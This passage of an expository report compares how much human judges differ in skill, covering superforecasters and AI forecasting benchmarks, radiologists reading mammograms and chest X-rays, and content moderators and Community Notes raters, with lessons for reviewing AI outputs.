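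The table can be used to roughly divide the superforecasters' lead into its sources. In the middle weeks, superforecasters were 0.20 points better than untrained people working alone. Trained people in ordinary teams, who had not been picked for talent, were 0.11 points better than those untrained people. Training and teamwork could therefore account for a little over half of the superforecasters' lead. The other 0.09 includes the effects of selection, unusually good teammates, and any extra motivation. In the first week, training and ordinary teams account for only 0.06 of a lead of 0.21, so these other factors mattered most when a question was new. This subtraction assumes that strong forecasters gain as much from training and teams as average ones do, which the experiment did not test.

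No one can divide the remainder further either, because the project put all 60 top performers into elite teams. If it had left a random 30 of them in ordinary teams, the difference between the two halves would have shown how much the elite teams contributed. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* gives a mixed explanation in which ability, practised skill, motivation and a stimulating environment reinforce one another, so superforecasters are partly found and partly made. An organisation that only promotes its top scorers and leaves them to work alone should expect much less than the full lead.

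### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, proposed a statistical model that can help show what better forecasters do better. The BIN model attributes forecasting error to three sources. Bias is a systematic error in one direction, such as expecting change too often. Information is how much forecasts vary with the things that determine the outcome. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

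Suppose that four forecasters face a long list of questions, and that the commonly known evidence makes each event 70% likely.

- The first says 70% every time and scores 0.42 on average.
- The second always says 90%. This is bias, and it raises the score to 0.50.
- The third says 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the rest, depending on mood. This is noise, and it also leads to 0.50.
- The fourth gives the same mixture of 90% and 50% but has studied the cases, and events in the two halves do happen 90% and 50% of the time. This is information, and the score falls to 0.34.

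The third and fourth forecasters produce identical sets of numbers, so we can tell which of them knows something only by looking at the outcomes. Satopää and colleagues therefore fitted the model to forecasts and outcomes together. They did this for pairs of groups, such as superforecasters and ordinary forecasters, to see which component differed between them. Noise here is a little different from Kahneman's noise, because a noise audit counts all disagreement between judges, including any that arises from one judge being better informed.

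According to a summary of the results in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, most of the known ways of improving accuracy work mainly by reducing noise. Training reduced noise slightly. Teamwork reduced it a lot, and also added information when the outcome was close and removed bias when it was far off. Superforecasters' advantage came from much the same mix of the three. But superforecasters worked in teams, so some of their steadiness probably came from colleagues who questioned stray numbers rather than from individual talent. The result is still useful for oversight, because much of the difference between good and average judges may be consistency, which an organisation can work on directly, unlike private insight.

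### How far the finding extends

Questions in the Good Judgment Project had to resolve, so each had a precise test of what would count as a yes, and they stayed open for 102 days on average and never for much more than a year. Skill at such questions may not carry over to slower or vaguer ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, ran a test with a somewhat longer range. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on subjects such as pandemics and nuclear war. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall. Both may have forecast well, but the superforecasters had no lead over people who knew the subject. (Their record on AI progress is poor, as a later section describes.) For oversight, the need for precise questions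 is probably a bigger worry than the time range. An overseer can soon find out whether a piece of code crashes, but may never get a clear answer on whether a research argument is sound.

The volunteers were also unusual. Entry required a university degree and about two hours of tests, 64% of participants had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. Leaving out weaker forecasters narrows the range of ability, so differences in the general population could well be larger than the project found. The volunteers' motivation is a stronger reason for caution, because they forecast for interest and standing, and a reviewer who checks AI outputs for a wage all day might not respond to a leaderboard in the same way.

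The main practical difficulty is the size of the pool. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) say the organiser should ideally start with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, then keep the top 2%, but they note that many settings do not allow this. Katsagounos and colleagues searched for superforecasters in a small pool in 2021 and got weaker results. This is to be expected, because an organiser with a small pool has to be less selective. The top 2% of a large group score about 2.4 standard deviations above its average. A firm with 50 analysts that wants a team of 12 must accept its top quarter, who score only about 1.3 above, partly through luck. Such a firm can still gain from choosing, but roughly half as much, and even less if it has few resolved questions to go by. Tests that predict forecasting skill, which a later section examines, could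 shorten the search.

### AI systems against the best humans

In 2026 the best AI forecasters drew level with superforecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on questions about future events. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Institute had projected parity for November 2026. By July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it could no longer statistically distinguish superforecasters from the leading AI systems, those of Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Harford reported in October that superforecasters scored 68.9 on the ForecastBench index, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100.

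Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The AI systems answered other questions, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The complaint about working alone is substantial, because much of the superforecasters' original lead may have come from teamwork.

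Good Judgment also complains that forecasters can copy. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human and AI, and found none that demonstrably beat the price it had been given. A forecaster can reach the top on those questions by repeating the market price, so we can learn little about anyone's judgement from a tie. The complaint applies less to questions built from data series such as share prices, on which many AI systems now outrank the superforecasters.

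The forecasting platform Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison. AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions there in the same season, and the AI systems cannot see the humans' answers. These professionals are not the Good Judgment superforecasters, but Metaculus uses them as its benchmark for the best human forecasting. Its head-to-head score is zero when the two sides are equal and negative when the humans are ahead. A team of the ten best AI systems scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the AI team scored −0.26 in the summer round, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment had defended itself by citing the Metaculus professionals' large winning margins, which have now disappeared. Individual humans kept a slight edge, with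 four of the ten professionals beating every AI system, down from nine in the spring.

AI systems have not yet reached parity on every kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, separates ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which estimate how likely one event would be if another happened first. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts. The experts Alexander consulted in November expected the systems to improve gradually at these. They would not guess whether the systems were now better or worse than an average smart person, but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

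## How much do doctors differ in reading the same images?

Reading screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms, is much more like checking AI outputs than forecasting is. The reader works through a long series of mammograms, nearly all from healthy women, and decides each time whether to recall the woman for further tests. The correct answer becomes known later, because many missed cancers cause symptoms or show up at the next screening. Screening programmes record these outcomes, so researchers can calculate catch and false-alarm rates for individual readers.

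### Screening mammograms

In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of them from women with cancer. They caught between 63% and 97% of the cancers and flagged between 15% and 66% of the healthy women. Some of this spread is luck, because there were so few cancers that even 28 identical radiologists would have had catch rates ranging from roughly 71% to 97%. But their false-alarm rates would have ranged only from about 29% to 43%, so the actual radiologists clearly differed in how readily they flagged healthy women. Some were also better at telling women with cancer from healthy women. The 21 who routinely read mammograms caught 85% of cancers and flagged 34% of healthy women, while the other seven caught 84% and flagged 44%. That gives a d-prime, a measure of this ability, of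 1.45 for the first group and 1.15 for the second.

Radiologists taking a test know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, so they may behave differently in real screening. Records from real screening avoid this problem, but each radiologist sees different women. *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms* summarises research by Joann Elmore, Diana Miglioretti and colleagues, who found false-alarm rates between 2.6% and 15.9%. When they adjusted for differences in patients, radiologists and testing, the range shrank by two thirds, to between 3.5% and 7.9%. Some of the variation this removed may have reflected real differences between radiologists, since the adjustment also covered their characteristics.

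Catch rates are harder to measure in clinical practice because cancers are rare. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, report clinical records for 83 US radiologists. Among the 58 who had read enough cancers to score, catch rates averaged 87% and ranged from 65% to 100%. But these radiologists had read only 26 cancers each on average, and some had read just ten. A radiologist with a true catch rate of 87% has about a 3% chance of catching six or fewer out of ten, so luck could explain the lowest scores. False-alarm rates across all 83 averaged 9% and went as high as 28%. Luck can't explain that range, because the radiologists had read an average of 3,554 mammograms each from women without cancer, enough to measure a false-alarm rate to within about one percentage point.

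Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, provide firmer evidence that catch rates differ. They followed 106,093 screenings at two Dutch units for two years. The eight radiologists who read the mammograms had catch rates ranging from 51.5% to 75.0%, a gap of 23.5 points. If all eight were equally skilled, chance would typically produce a gap of about 14 points with this many cancers.

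The Dutch radiologists referred between 0.9% and 1.5% of women for further tests, and those who referred more women also caught more cancers (a correlation of 0.75). Different thresholds for referral therefore probably explain part of the gap, although some correlation would be expected anyway because every cancer caught is also a referral. Experience does not seem to explain it, since the number of months a radiologist had spent in screening had almost no correlation with cancers found per 1,000 women. But all eight had at least three years' experience and read more than 6,500 mammograms a year, so this result can't be extended to novices. The second reader of a mammogram could also see the first reader's opinion, which may have made the eight look more alike than they were.

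In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) studied the English screening programme, where two people read each mammogram. They analysed 401,682 women whose two readers had worked independently, with 192 readers in all. At repeat screenings, the readers agreed on 97% of women, but readers recall so few women that two of them would agree most of the time even if they chose whom to recall at random. Of the women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both wanted to recall only 46%. Agreement in this group was much higher for women who had a cancer diagnosis by the next screening (82%) than for the rest (38%).

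Agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates. Quinn and colleagues conclude that such readers appear to recall different additional women, which suggests that many of the extra recalls are noise. If these readers agreed on which images were most suspicious and only recalled women at a lower level of suspicion, their extra recalls would mostly be the same borderline cases.

### Breast biopsies

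If a recalled woman has a biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. Elmore and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 US pathologists to diagnose 60 cases each, from a pool of 240. Overall, 75% of their answers matched a diagnosis that three experts had agreed on. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Pathologists gave a milder diagnosis than the experts in 35% of atypia readings and a more serious one in 17%. Those who saw fewer breast cases each week disagreed with the experts more often.

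The ground truth here is expert opinion, which is less reliable than the later cancer diagnoses that the mammography researchers used. Working independently, the three experts all gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases, and they then discussed the rest. Some of the pathologists' "errors" on atypia may therefore be reasonable disagreement about the boundaries between categories.

### Separating skill from threshold in pneumonia diagnoses

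A radiologist who flags more patients than a colleague may be more cautious or less able to tell who is ill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a way to separate the two explanations. Their final data set covers 3,199 radiologists and 4.66 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015. After a radiologist reports on an X-ray, the treating physician decides, in consultation with the radiologist, whether to diagnose pneumonia and prescribe antibiotics.

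Pneumonia diagnosis has the selective-labels problem. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, so false alarms go undetected. Misses can be detected later because untreated pneumonia eventually produces clear symptoms. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days.

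An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so among patients who arrive at the same place at similar times, the choice of radiologist is close to random. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders, including age, temperature and white blood cell count. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient would get a diagnosis, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed often.

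Random assignment allows a simple test of skill. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists see similar patients, and one flags 20 more per 1,000. Each extra flag either catches a case the other radiologist would have missed or is a false alarm, which leaves the number of misses unchanged. The radiologist who flags more should therefore have, on average, between zero and 20 fewer misses per 1,000 patients. In the data, radiologists who flagged more had more misses, about 29 for every 100 extra flags. If assignment is random, the radiologists who flag most must on average be less skilled, by enough to outweigh the cases their extra flags catch.

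To measure skill and threshold separately, Chan and colleagues used a model in which each patient's true condition lies on a continuous scale and the radiologist sees it with some error. Skill is the correlation between the true condition and what the radiologist sees, from 0 (no information) to 1 (no error). As in signal detection theory, the radiologist flags every patient who looks worse than some threshold. That threshold depends on the radiologist's skill and on how they weigh a miss against a false alarm. In this model, only one combination of skill and weighting fits each pair of diagnosis and miss rates, so the researchers can estimate both from the observed rates.

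Skill ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and this ratio ranged from 5.6 to 7.9 between the same percentiles. Chan and colleagues simulated giving every radiologist average skill while leaving their weighting of misses against false alarms unchanged. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. In a separate simulation that equalised the weighting instead, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29% and variation in miss rates did not change significantly. Skill therefore explains most of the variation in miss rates, while skill and weighting both affect diagnosis rates.

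More skilled radiologists tended to be older and to spend more of their time on chest X-rays. They also took longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones, so part of what the model measures as skill may be effort.

### Why less skilled radiologists flag more

If a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should flag any patient whose chance of pneumonia is above one in eight. A highly skilled radiologist can tell that most patients are either well above or well below that threshold. A less skilled one is unsure about many images, giving each, say, a 25% chance of pneumonia, and is right to flag them all. Matthew Gentzkow, a senior fellow at Stanford's SIEPR, says in the institute's article *Missed diagnoses* that it takes "a very good doctor to know when not to do things".

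Under the model's formula, the ideal flagging rate for a radiologist with the average weighting falls from about 11.8% of at-risk patients at the 10th percentile of skill to 9.5% at the 90th.

The conclusion holds only if misses are worse than false alarms. When false alarms do more harm, as they might if each one halts an expensive operation, the less skilled judge should flag fewer cases than the skilled one. And a judge with almost no skill who is looking for something rare may do best to flag nothing.

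### What a uniform flagging rate would do

Guidelines that make all doctors decide alike can do harm if doctors differ in skill. According to SIEPR, health economists have usually attributed differences between doctors to preferences or practice styles. On that view, such guidelines should reduce waste and improve health.

Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia, and a missed case does seven times as much harm as a false alarm.

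- The skilled radiologist finds 100 X-rays suspicious, and 91 of them show pneumonia. The other 900 look clear but include nine cases.
- The less skilled radiologist finds 100 suspicious, of which 60 show pneumonia, and another 100 doubtful, of which 25 do. The remaining 800 look clear but include 15 cases.

When the radiologists can choose how many X-rays to flag, the skilled one flags 100 and the less skilled one flags 200. The table compares this with what happens under rules that make both flag the same share. A radiologist who has to flag only part of a pile picks X-rays from it at random.

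| Rule | Flags by skilled radiologist | Flags by less skilled radiologist | Total misses | Total false alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses | 100 | 200 | 24 | 124 | 292 |
| Both flag 10% | 100 | 100 | 49 | 49 | 392 |
| Both flag 15% | 150 | 150 | 36 | 136 | 388 |
| Both flag 20% | 200 | 200 | 23 | 223 | 384 |

The 15% rule keeps the total number of flags at 300 but produces 12 more misses. It makes the skilled radiologist flag 50 X-rays that look clear and the less skilled one pass 50 doubtful ones. Even the best uniform rate, 20%, does about a third more harm than letting each radiologist choose.

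This example exaggerates the difference in skill to make the mechanism visible. In the veterans' data, Chan and colleagues estimate that the best uniform rate would do almost exactly as well as current practice, scoring −0.002 (standard error 0.015) on a scale where 0 is current practice and 1 is no errors. Giving each radiologist the ideal threshold for their skill would gain only 0.004. Raising the skill of the weakest quarter to the 25th percentile would gain 0.059, and raising everyone below the median to the median would gain 0.144. These estimates are strong evidence that a uniform rate is a poor substitute for better skill, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

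Uniform rates are useful when judges' priorities are badly wrong. If radiologists cared far more about misses than society does, Chan and colleagues' model would favour a common threshold over training. A company faces the same choice when its reviewers flag very different shares of similar AI outputs. Before it sets a common target, it should check whether the reviewers who flag more also miss fewer errors. If they don't, the target will hide a skill problem without solving it.

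### What the estimates depend on

The study's most important assumption is that patients were randomly assigned to radiologists, and it does not hold perfectly. Across all 104 local hospital groups, radiologists who diagnosed more often had patients with a slightly higher predicted risk of a miss. In the 44 groups where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, this imbalance almost disappeared, yet the link between diagnosing more and missing more was stronger, at 34 extra misses per 100 extra diagnoses. The link also held for all 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics that Chan and colleagues tried as controls, so uneven assignment is unlikely to explain it.

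The definition of a miss is more open to question. Some patients go to a different hospital when they get worse, and others catch pneumonia after the X-ray. The main findings held when Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis with patients who relied heavily on the veterans' system, and again when they counted only misses serious enough for a hospital admission. They also allowed for 2.6% of at-risk patients without visible pneumonia to develop it later. A radiologist who writes hesitant reports could still look worse than equally skilled colleagues, because those reports may prompt physicians to ask patients to come back, which would reveal more of the misses.

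The 39% and 78% figures depend on stronger assumptions than the basic finding that skill varies. They assume that signals are bell-shaped and that skill has a single dimension, which rules out a radiologist who is better at recognising healthy lungs but worse at recognising sick ones. The model also assumes that radiologists know how skilled they are. If a radiologist overestimates their ability and flags too few cases, this will appear in the model as a lack of concern about misses. Because a diagnosis is a joint decision, "skill" also includes how clearly a radiologist communicates and how much help they get from colleagues.

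### How screening programmes manage reader skill

Breast screening programmes try to ensure skill partly by requiring practice. The English readers in Quinn and colleagues' study had to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, whereas US federal rules require 960 over two years. Minimum volumes are easy to enforce, and there is some evidence for them, since routine readers discriminate better. But clinics may also give more of this work to people already good at it, and the Dutch radiologists differed widely even though all would have met the English minimum.

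Programmes also audit readers' results, which takes time. *Look how far we have come*, a paper on the Australian-developed test-set scheme BREAST, gives a rate of about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in high-income countries. At that rate, a reader who sees 5,000 mammograms a year will see about 40 to 75 cancers. In the earlier example of 200 reviewers, measuring a catch rate with a reliability of 0.8 took about 92 known errors. A mammogram reader would need between one and two and a half years to see that many cancers, and the programme would then wait up to three more years for the missed ones to appear.

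Test sets reveal differences between readers more quickly. All readers in the UK programme must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). Its test sets are available twice a year, and each has 60 cases, typically including an unusually large number of difficult cancers (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). Experts follow up readers who score far below their peers, for instance with a review of their practice or further training.

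Because false alarms were increasing, the scheme's organisers offered an optional set in 2021 that taught readers to recognise harmless features. Among 317 readers who took the regular sets before and after it, the recall rate fell significantly. These readers may have raised their threshold for recall rather than become better at telling harmless features from suspicious ones.

The evidence is mixed on how well scores on these tests predict performance in real screening. Miglioretti and colleagues gave their 83 radiologists one of four test sets with 109 mammograms each, and 48 of them took a fifth set two years later. Some sets contained 15 cancers and others 30. On the sets with 15 cancers that were harder to spot, radiologists' catch rates had a correlation of 0.46 with their catch rates in practice, and the correlation for correctly clearing healthy women was 0.24. On the sets with 30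 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. In earlier studies they review, PERFORMS scores for 39 UK readers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 with several measures of real performance, while a test of 27 US radiologists found no evidence of a link for catch rates.

Measurement error explains some of the weak correlation. With the figures from the reviewer example, a test with 30 cancers and a clinical record with 26 would be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.55, even if they measured exactly the same skill. But including more cancers should have made the test more reliable, and the sets with 30 reflected practice less well. Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that a test reflects practice better when cancers are rare and hard to see. Their samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.46 runs from 0.16 to 0.69. Still, the result casts some doubt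 on tests that are packed with cancers to save time, and on plans to measure AI reviewers with a short, heavily seeded test.

A larger comparison also found a weak link between PERFORMS scores and performance in real screening. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data*, divided 447 readers into four groups according to whether their cancer detection and recall rates in real screening were high or low. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored significantly better on PERFORMS than those with both low detection and poor specificity, but the reported test statistic implies that group membership accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

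Because these scores are only loosely tied to practice, they are a poor basis for ranking ordinary readers, but they can still flag readers who may be doing very badly. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) used the test in an international screening trial, described in *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, and found that 2.7% of participants had extremely low cancer detection and 1.8% were extremely poor at clearing healthy women. These groups are small enough that a programme can retest them and check their real cases before deciding whether they need training.

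## How much do content moderators differ, and when is a difference an error?

Content moderators, who decide whether a post may stay on a platform, seldom have anything like the later diagnosis that usually shows whether a mammogram reader was right. Their work is close to checking AI outputs, since they compare a long stream of text and images with a written policy. They also work fast. A University of Queensland (2025) researcher interviewed moderators in India who routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each.

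### What platforms disclose

Platforms publish almost nothing about the accuracy of individual moderators. Employers do track it, as shown by the accuracy targets that the moderators in India had to meet. But outsiders can't see the scores, and often can't see the detailed guidelines the scores are based on.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The reporting template also covers how many human moderators a platform employs and how many appeals succeed, as Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains. But these reports don't show whether a platform's best moderators catch twice as many violations as its worst.

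Appeals provide little information about individual moderators either. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine between April 2025 and March 2026. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the overall error rate is probably far lower. The figure also combines mistakes made by people and by automated tools.

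### Agreement on the same posts

To compare moderators, researchers need several of them to judge the same posts. *Venire* (2024), which describes a tool for moderation teams, cites audits in which moderators disagreed on 16% and 23% of cases. It identifies only two studies that had directly measured disagreement between moderators, both using comments from large Reddit communities.

Whether 16% is a lot depends on how often moderators remove posts. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance:

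kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two moderators each remove half of all comments, they will agree on 50% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of 0.68. If each removes only 10%, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 84% gives a kappa of 0.11.

Kappa is often near 0.5 when people judge offensive posts. It was 0.50 for hate speech in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). In *BAN-PL* (2023), three working moderators from the Polish platform Wykop labelled 134 posts without the context they normally see, and their kappa was 0.59. Wykop sends each flagged item to five of its 14 moderators and follows the majority, so one could calculate from its records how often each moderator is in the minority.

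Written rules help people agree, especially when the rules are narrow. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged posts that Facebook had deleted. Their kappa was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's published standards and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinions. In *HateModerate* (2023), annotators only had to check whether an example matched one specific guideline, and they agreed about 90% of the time. But people can still disagree about how a written policy applies to hard cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people looked at posts on which two AI models had applied Bluesky's policy differently and judged which decision was better. Their kappa was only 0.27.

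*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities with 783 human moderators. About one case in seven contained conflicting decisions. In many of these, a bot removed a comment and a person then restored it. When one person reversed another, the second had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experienced moderators correct inexperienced ones. That may be true, but they treat the last decision as the correct one, and newer volunteers may hesitate to overrule senior colleagues. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher than one in seven, because a conflict appears in the logs only if a second moderator acts on the same comment.

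All these figures describe groups, so a kappa of 0.5 could mean that every moderator is somewhat erratic, or that most are consistent and a few are very poor. None of this research gives a range of individual catch rates like the one for the Dutch radiologists.

### Three reasons to disagree about one post

Content moderators make errors of skill when they misunderstand the policy or get the facts wrong. Moderators who do neither can still disagree because their values differ.

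Suppose someone writes on election day: "Northgate polling station is closed. The cockroaches on the council don't want us to vote." The platform bans false information about voting, comparisons of ethnic or religious groups to vermin, and "degrading abuse", which it does not define. The polling station did close that morning because of a burst pipe. Four moderators see the post.

- Ana removes it under the vermin rule. She is wrong about the policy, because councillors are not an ethnic or religious group.
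- Ben removes it as false information about voting. He knows the policy but wrongly believes that the station is open.
- Carla removes it as degrading abuse. She knows the rules and the facts, and thinks such language drives people out of public life.
- Dev leaves it up. He knows the rules and the facts too, but considers the insult ordinary political speech.

Ana would change her mind if she reread the rule, and Ben would change his if he saw the council's notice. Neither document would settle the dispute between Carla and Dev, but the platform could settle it by defining "degrading abuse". If the definition exempted insults to politicians and Carla still removed the post, she would be breaking the policy, but her values would be no more mistaken than before.

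The verdicts alone don't show any of this. Three of the four moderators removed the post, so scoring them by agreement would reward Ana and Ben for their mistakes and penalise Dev, who made none. A platform could tell these cases apart by asking moderators to name the rule and the facts behind each decision.

### One policy or a spread of views

Platforms can respond to disagreement among moderators by training them and holding them to a written policy. Users then get similar treatment whoever reviews their posts, and they can cite the policy when they appeal. The policy also provides the ground truth for measuring moderators' skill.

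But higher agreement does not always mean better judgement. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) warns that training can increase agreement on hate speech by removing meaningful differences in how people interpret it. What a policy means in practice also depends on who applies it. The Arab annotators thought most of the Facebook deletions they reviewed were wrong, even under Facebook's own standards.

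Other researchers want to keep the spread of views. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They published the individual ratings instead of a single label per conversation. They excluded 19 raters for signs of carelessness that don't depend on a rater's values, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

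The majority's verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert saw a problem and the majority did not, while the reverse happened in 4%. Random mistakes would probably be less lopsided, so the experts most likely had a lower threshold or a stricter idea of what is unsafe. A company that scored these experts by agreement with the majority would have given them only 66%. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from rater error needs more work.

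The developer of a system that must give one answer still has to decide whose view prevails. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to make that choice openly. The study used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. Annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. A conventional classifier trained on such data learns the majority's view. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, based on its text, the annotator's other ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to.

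The developer then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and can add members of a group when a comment concerns that group. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. On a five-point scale, its predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

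That 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The method gives the developer considerable power, and the jurors' votes are predictions of how people who never saw the comment would judge it. A balanced jury also can't correct a false belief that most of its members share. Ben's mistake about the polling station doesn't need to be represented on a jury. A written policy and factual checks are the right remedy for errors like his and Ana's, but a jury could help decide between Carla's view and Dev's.

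An organisation that selects raters by how often they agree with the majority can easily lose minority views. Suppose raters judge 100 items, and a minority group's values lead it to the opposite verdict on 25 of them. Careful raters apply their own group's standard correctly 90% of the time. A careful majority rater will then match the majority's standard on 90 items, and a careless majority rater who is right only 75% of the time will match it on 75. A careful minority rater will match it on about 70, made up of about 68 of the 75 items where the groups agree and the two or three others where the rater misapplies the minority's standard. With a cut-off of 73, the organisation would keep the careless majority rater and drop the careful minority rater. Agreement among the remaining raters would then rise, which would look like an improvement in quality.

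### How Community Notes finds agreement

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and others rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system keeps raters with opposing views, but X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X infers the camps from people's rating histories instead of asking about their politics. It uses matrix factorisation, a method that explains a huge table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the terms plain names:

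predicted rating = general mood + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that positions lie on a line with zero as the neutral midpoint. The last term is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. A note that pleases only one camp gets a position far from zero, and its helpfulness score reflects only the approval left over after accounting for positions and raters' leniency. According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note must have a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, have a position within 0.5 of zero, and pass some further checks to appear publicly.

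Suppose the general mood is 0.3 and all raters are equally friendly, with 80% of them at position +1 and 20% at −1.

- Everyone at +1 rates the first note 1, and everyone at −1 rates it 0. Its average rating is 0.80, but the formula fits these ratings with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a position of 0.5. X does not show it.
- Both camps give the second note an average of 0.75. Its helpfulness is 0.45 and its position is 0, so it qualifies despite the lower average.

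The algorithm also applies shrinkage. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to each note. The second note would therefore need about 72 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with an unshrunk score of 0.60 would need 18. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every other main check, about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

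### How a rater's record counts

A rater's influence depends partly on past agreement with the system's final decisions. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an older version of X's documentation, gives this formula:

rater's score = (ratings that matched the final status − 10 × highly abusive notes rated helpful) / valid ratings

A rating is generally valid only if it is made within 48 hours and before the note's status is known, so people can't raise their scores by copying the result. The algorithm scores notes twice, and the second round excludes anyone with a score below 0.66. A rater with 36 matches out of 50 scores 0.72 and stays in. If that person had also rated one highly abusive note helpful, their score would drop to 0.52 and they would be excluded.

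The score measures agreement, because no answer key exists. The danger to minority views is smaller here than in the earlier example, since notes that split the camps usually get no final status and don't count for or against anyone. But raters may still feel pressure to conform. In September 2022 the platform began basing the right to write notes on this kind of agreement. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their alignment with a note fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes.

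Alimohammadi and colleagues suspect that raters started to vote for the expected winner. But raters would also vote less along camp lines if they had become fairer. We can't tell from the timing which explanation is right, because the platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October.

One proposal is to give more weight to raters whose behaviour is predictable once the model accounts for their friendliness and position. This reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. It would protect consistent dissenters, but it would also favour people who always vote with their camp, because their ratings are predictable even when they are wrong.

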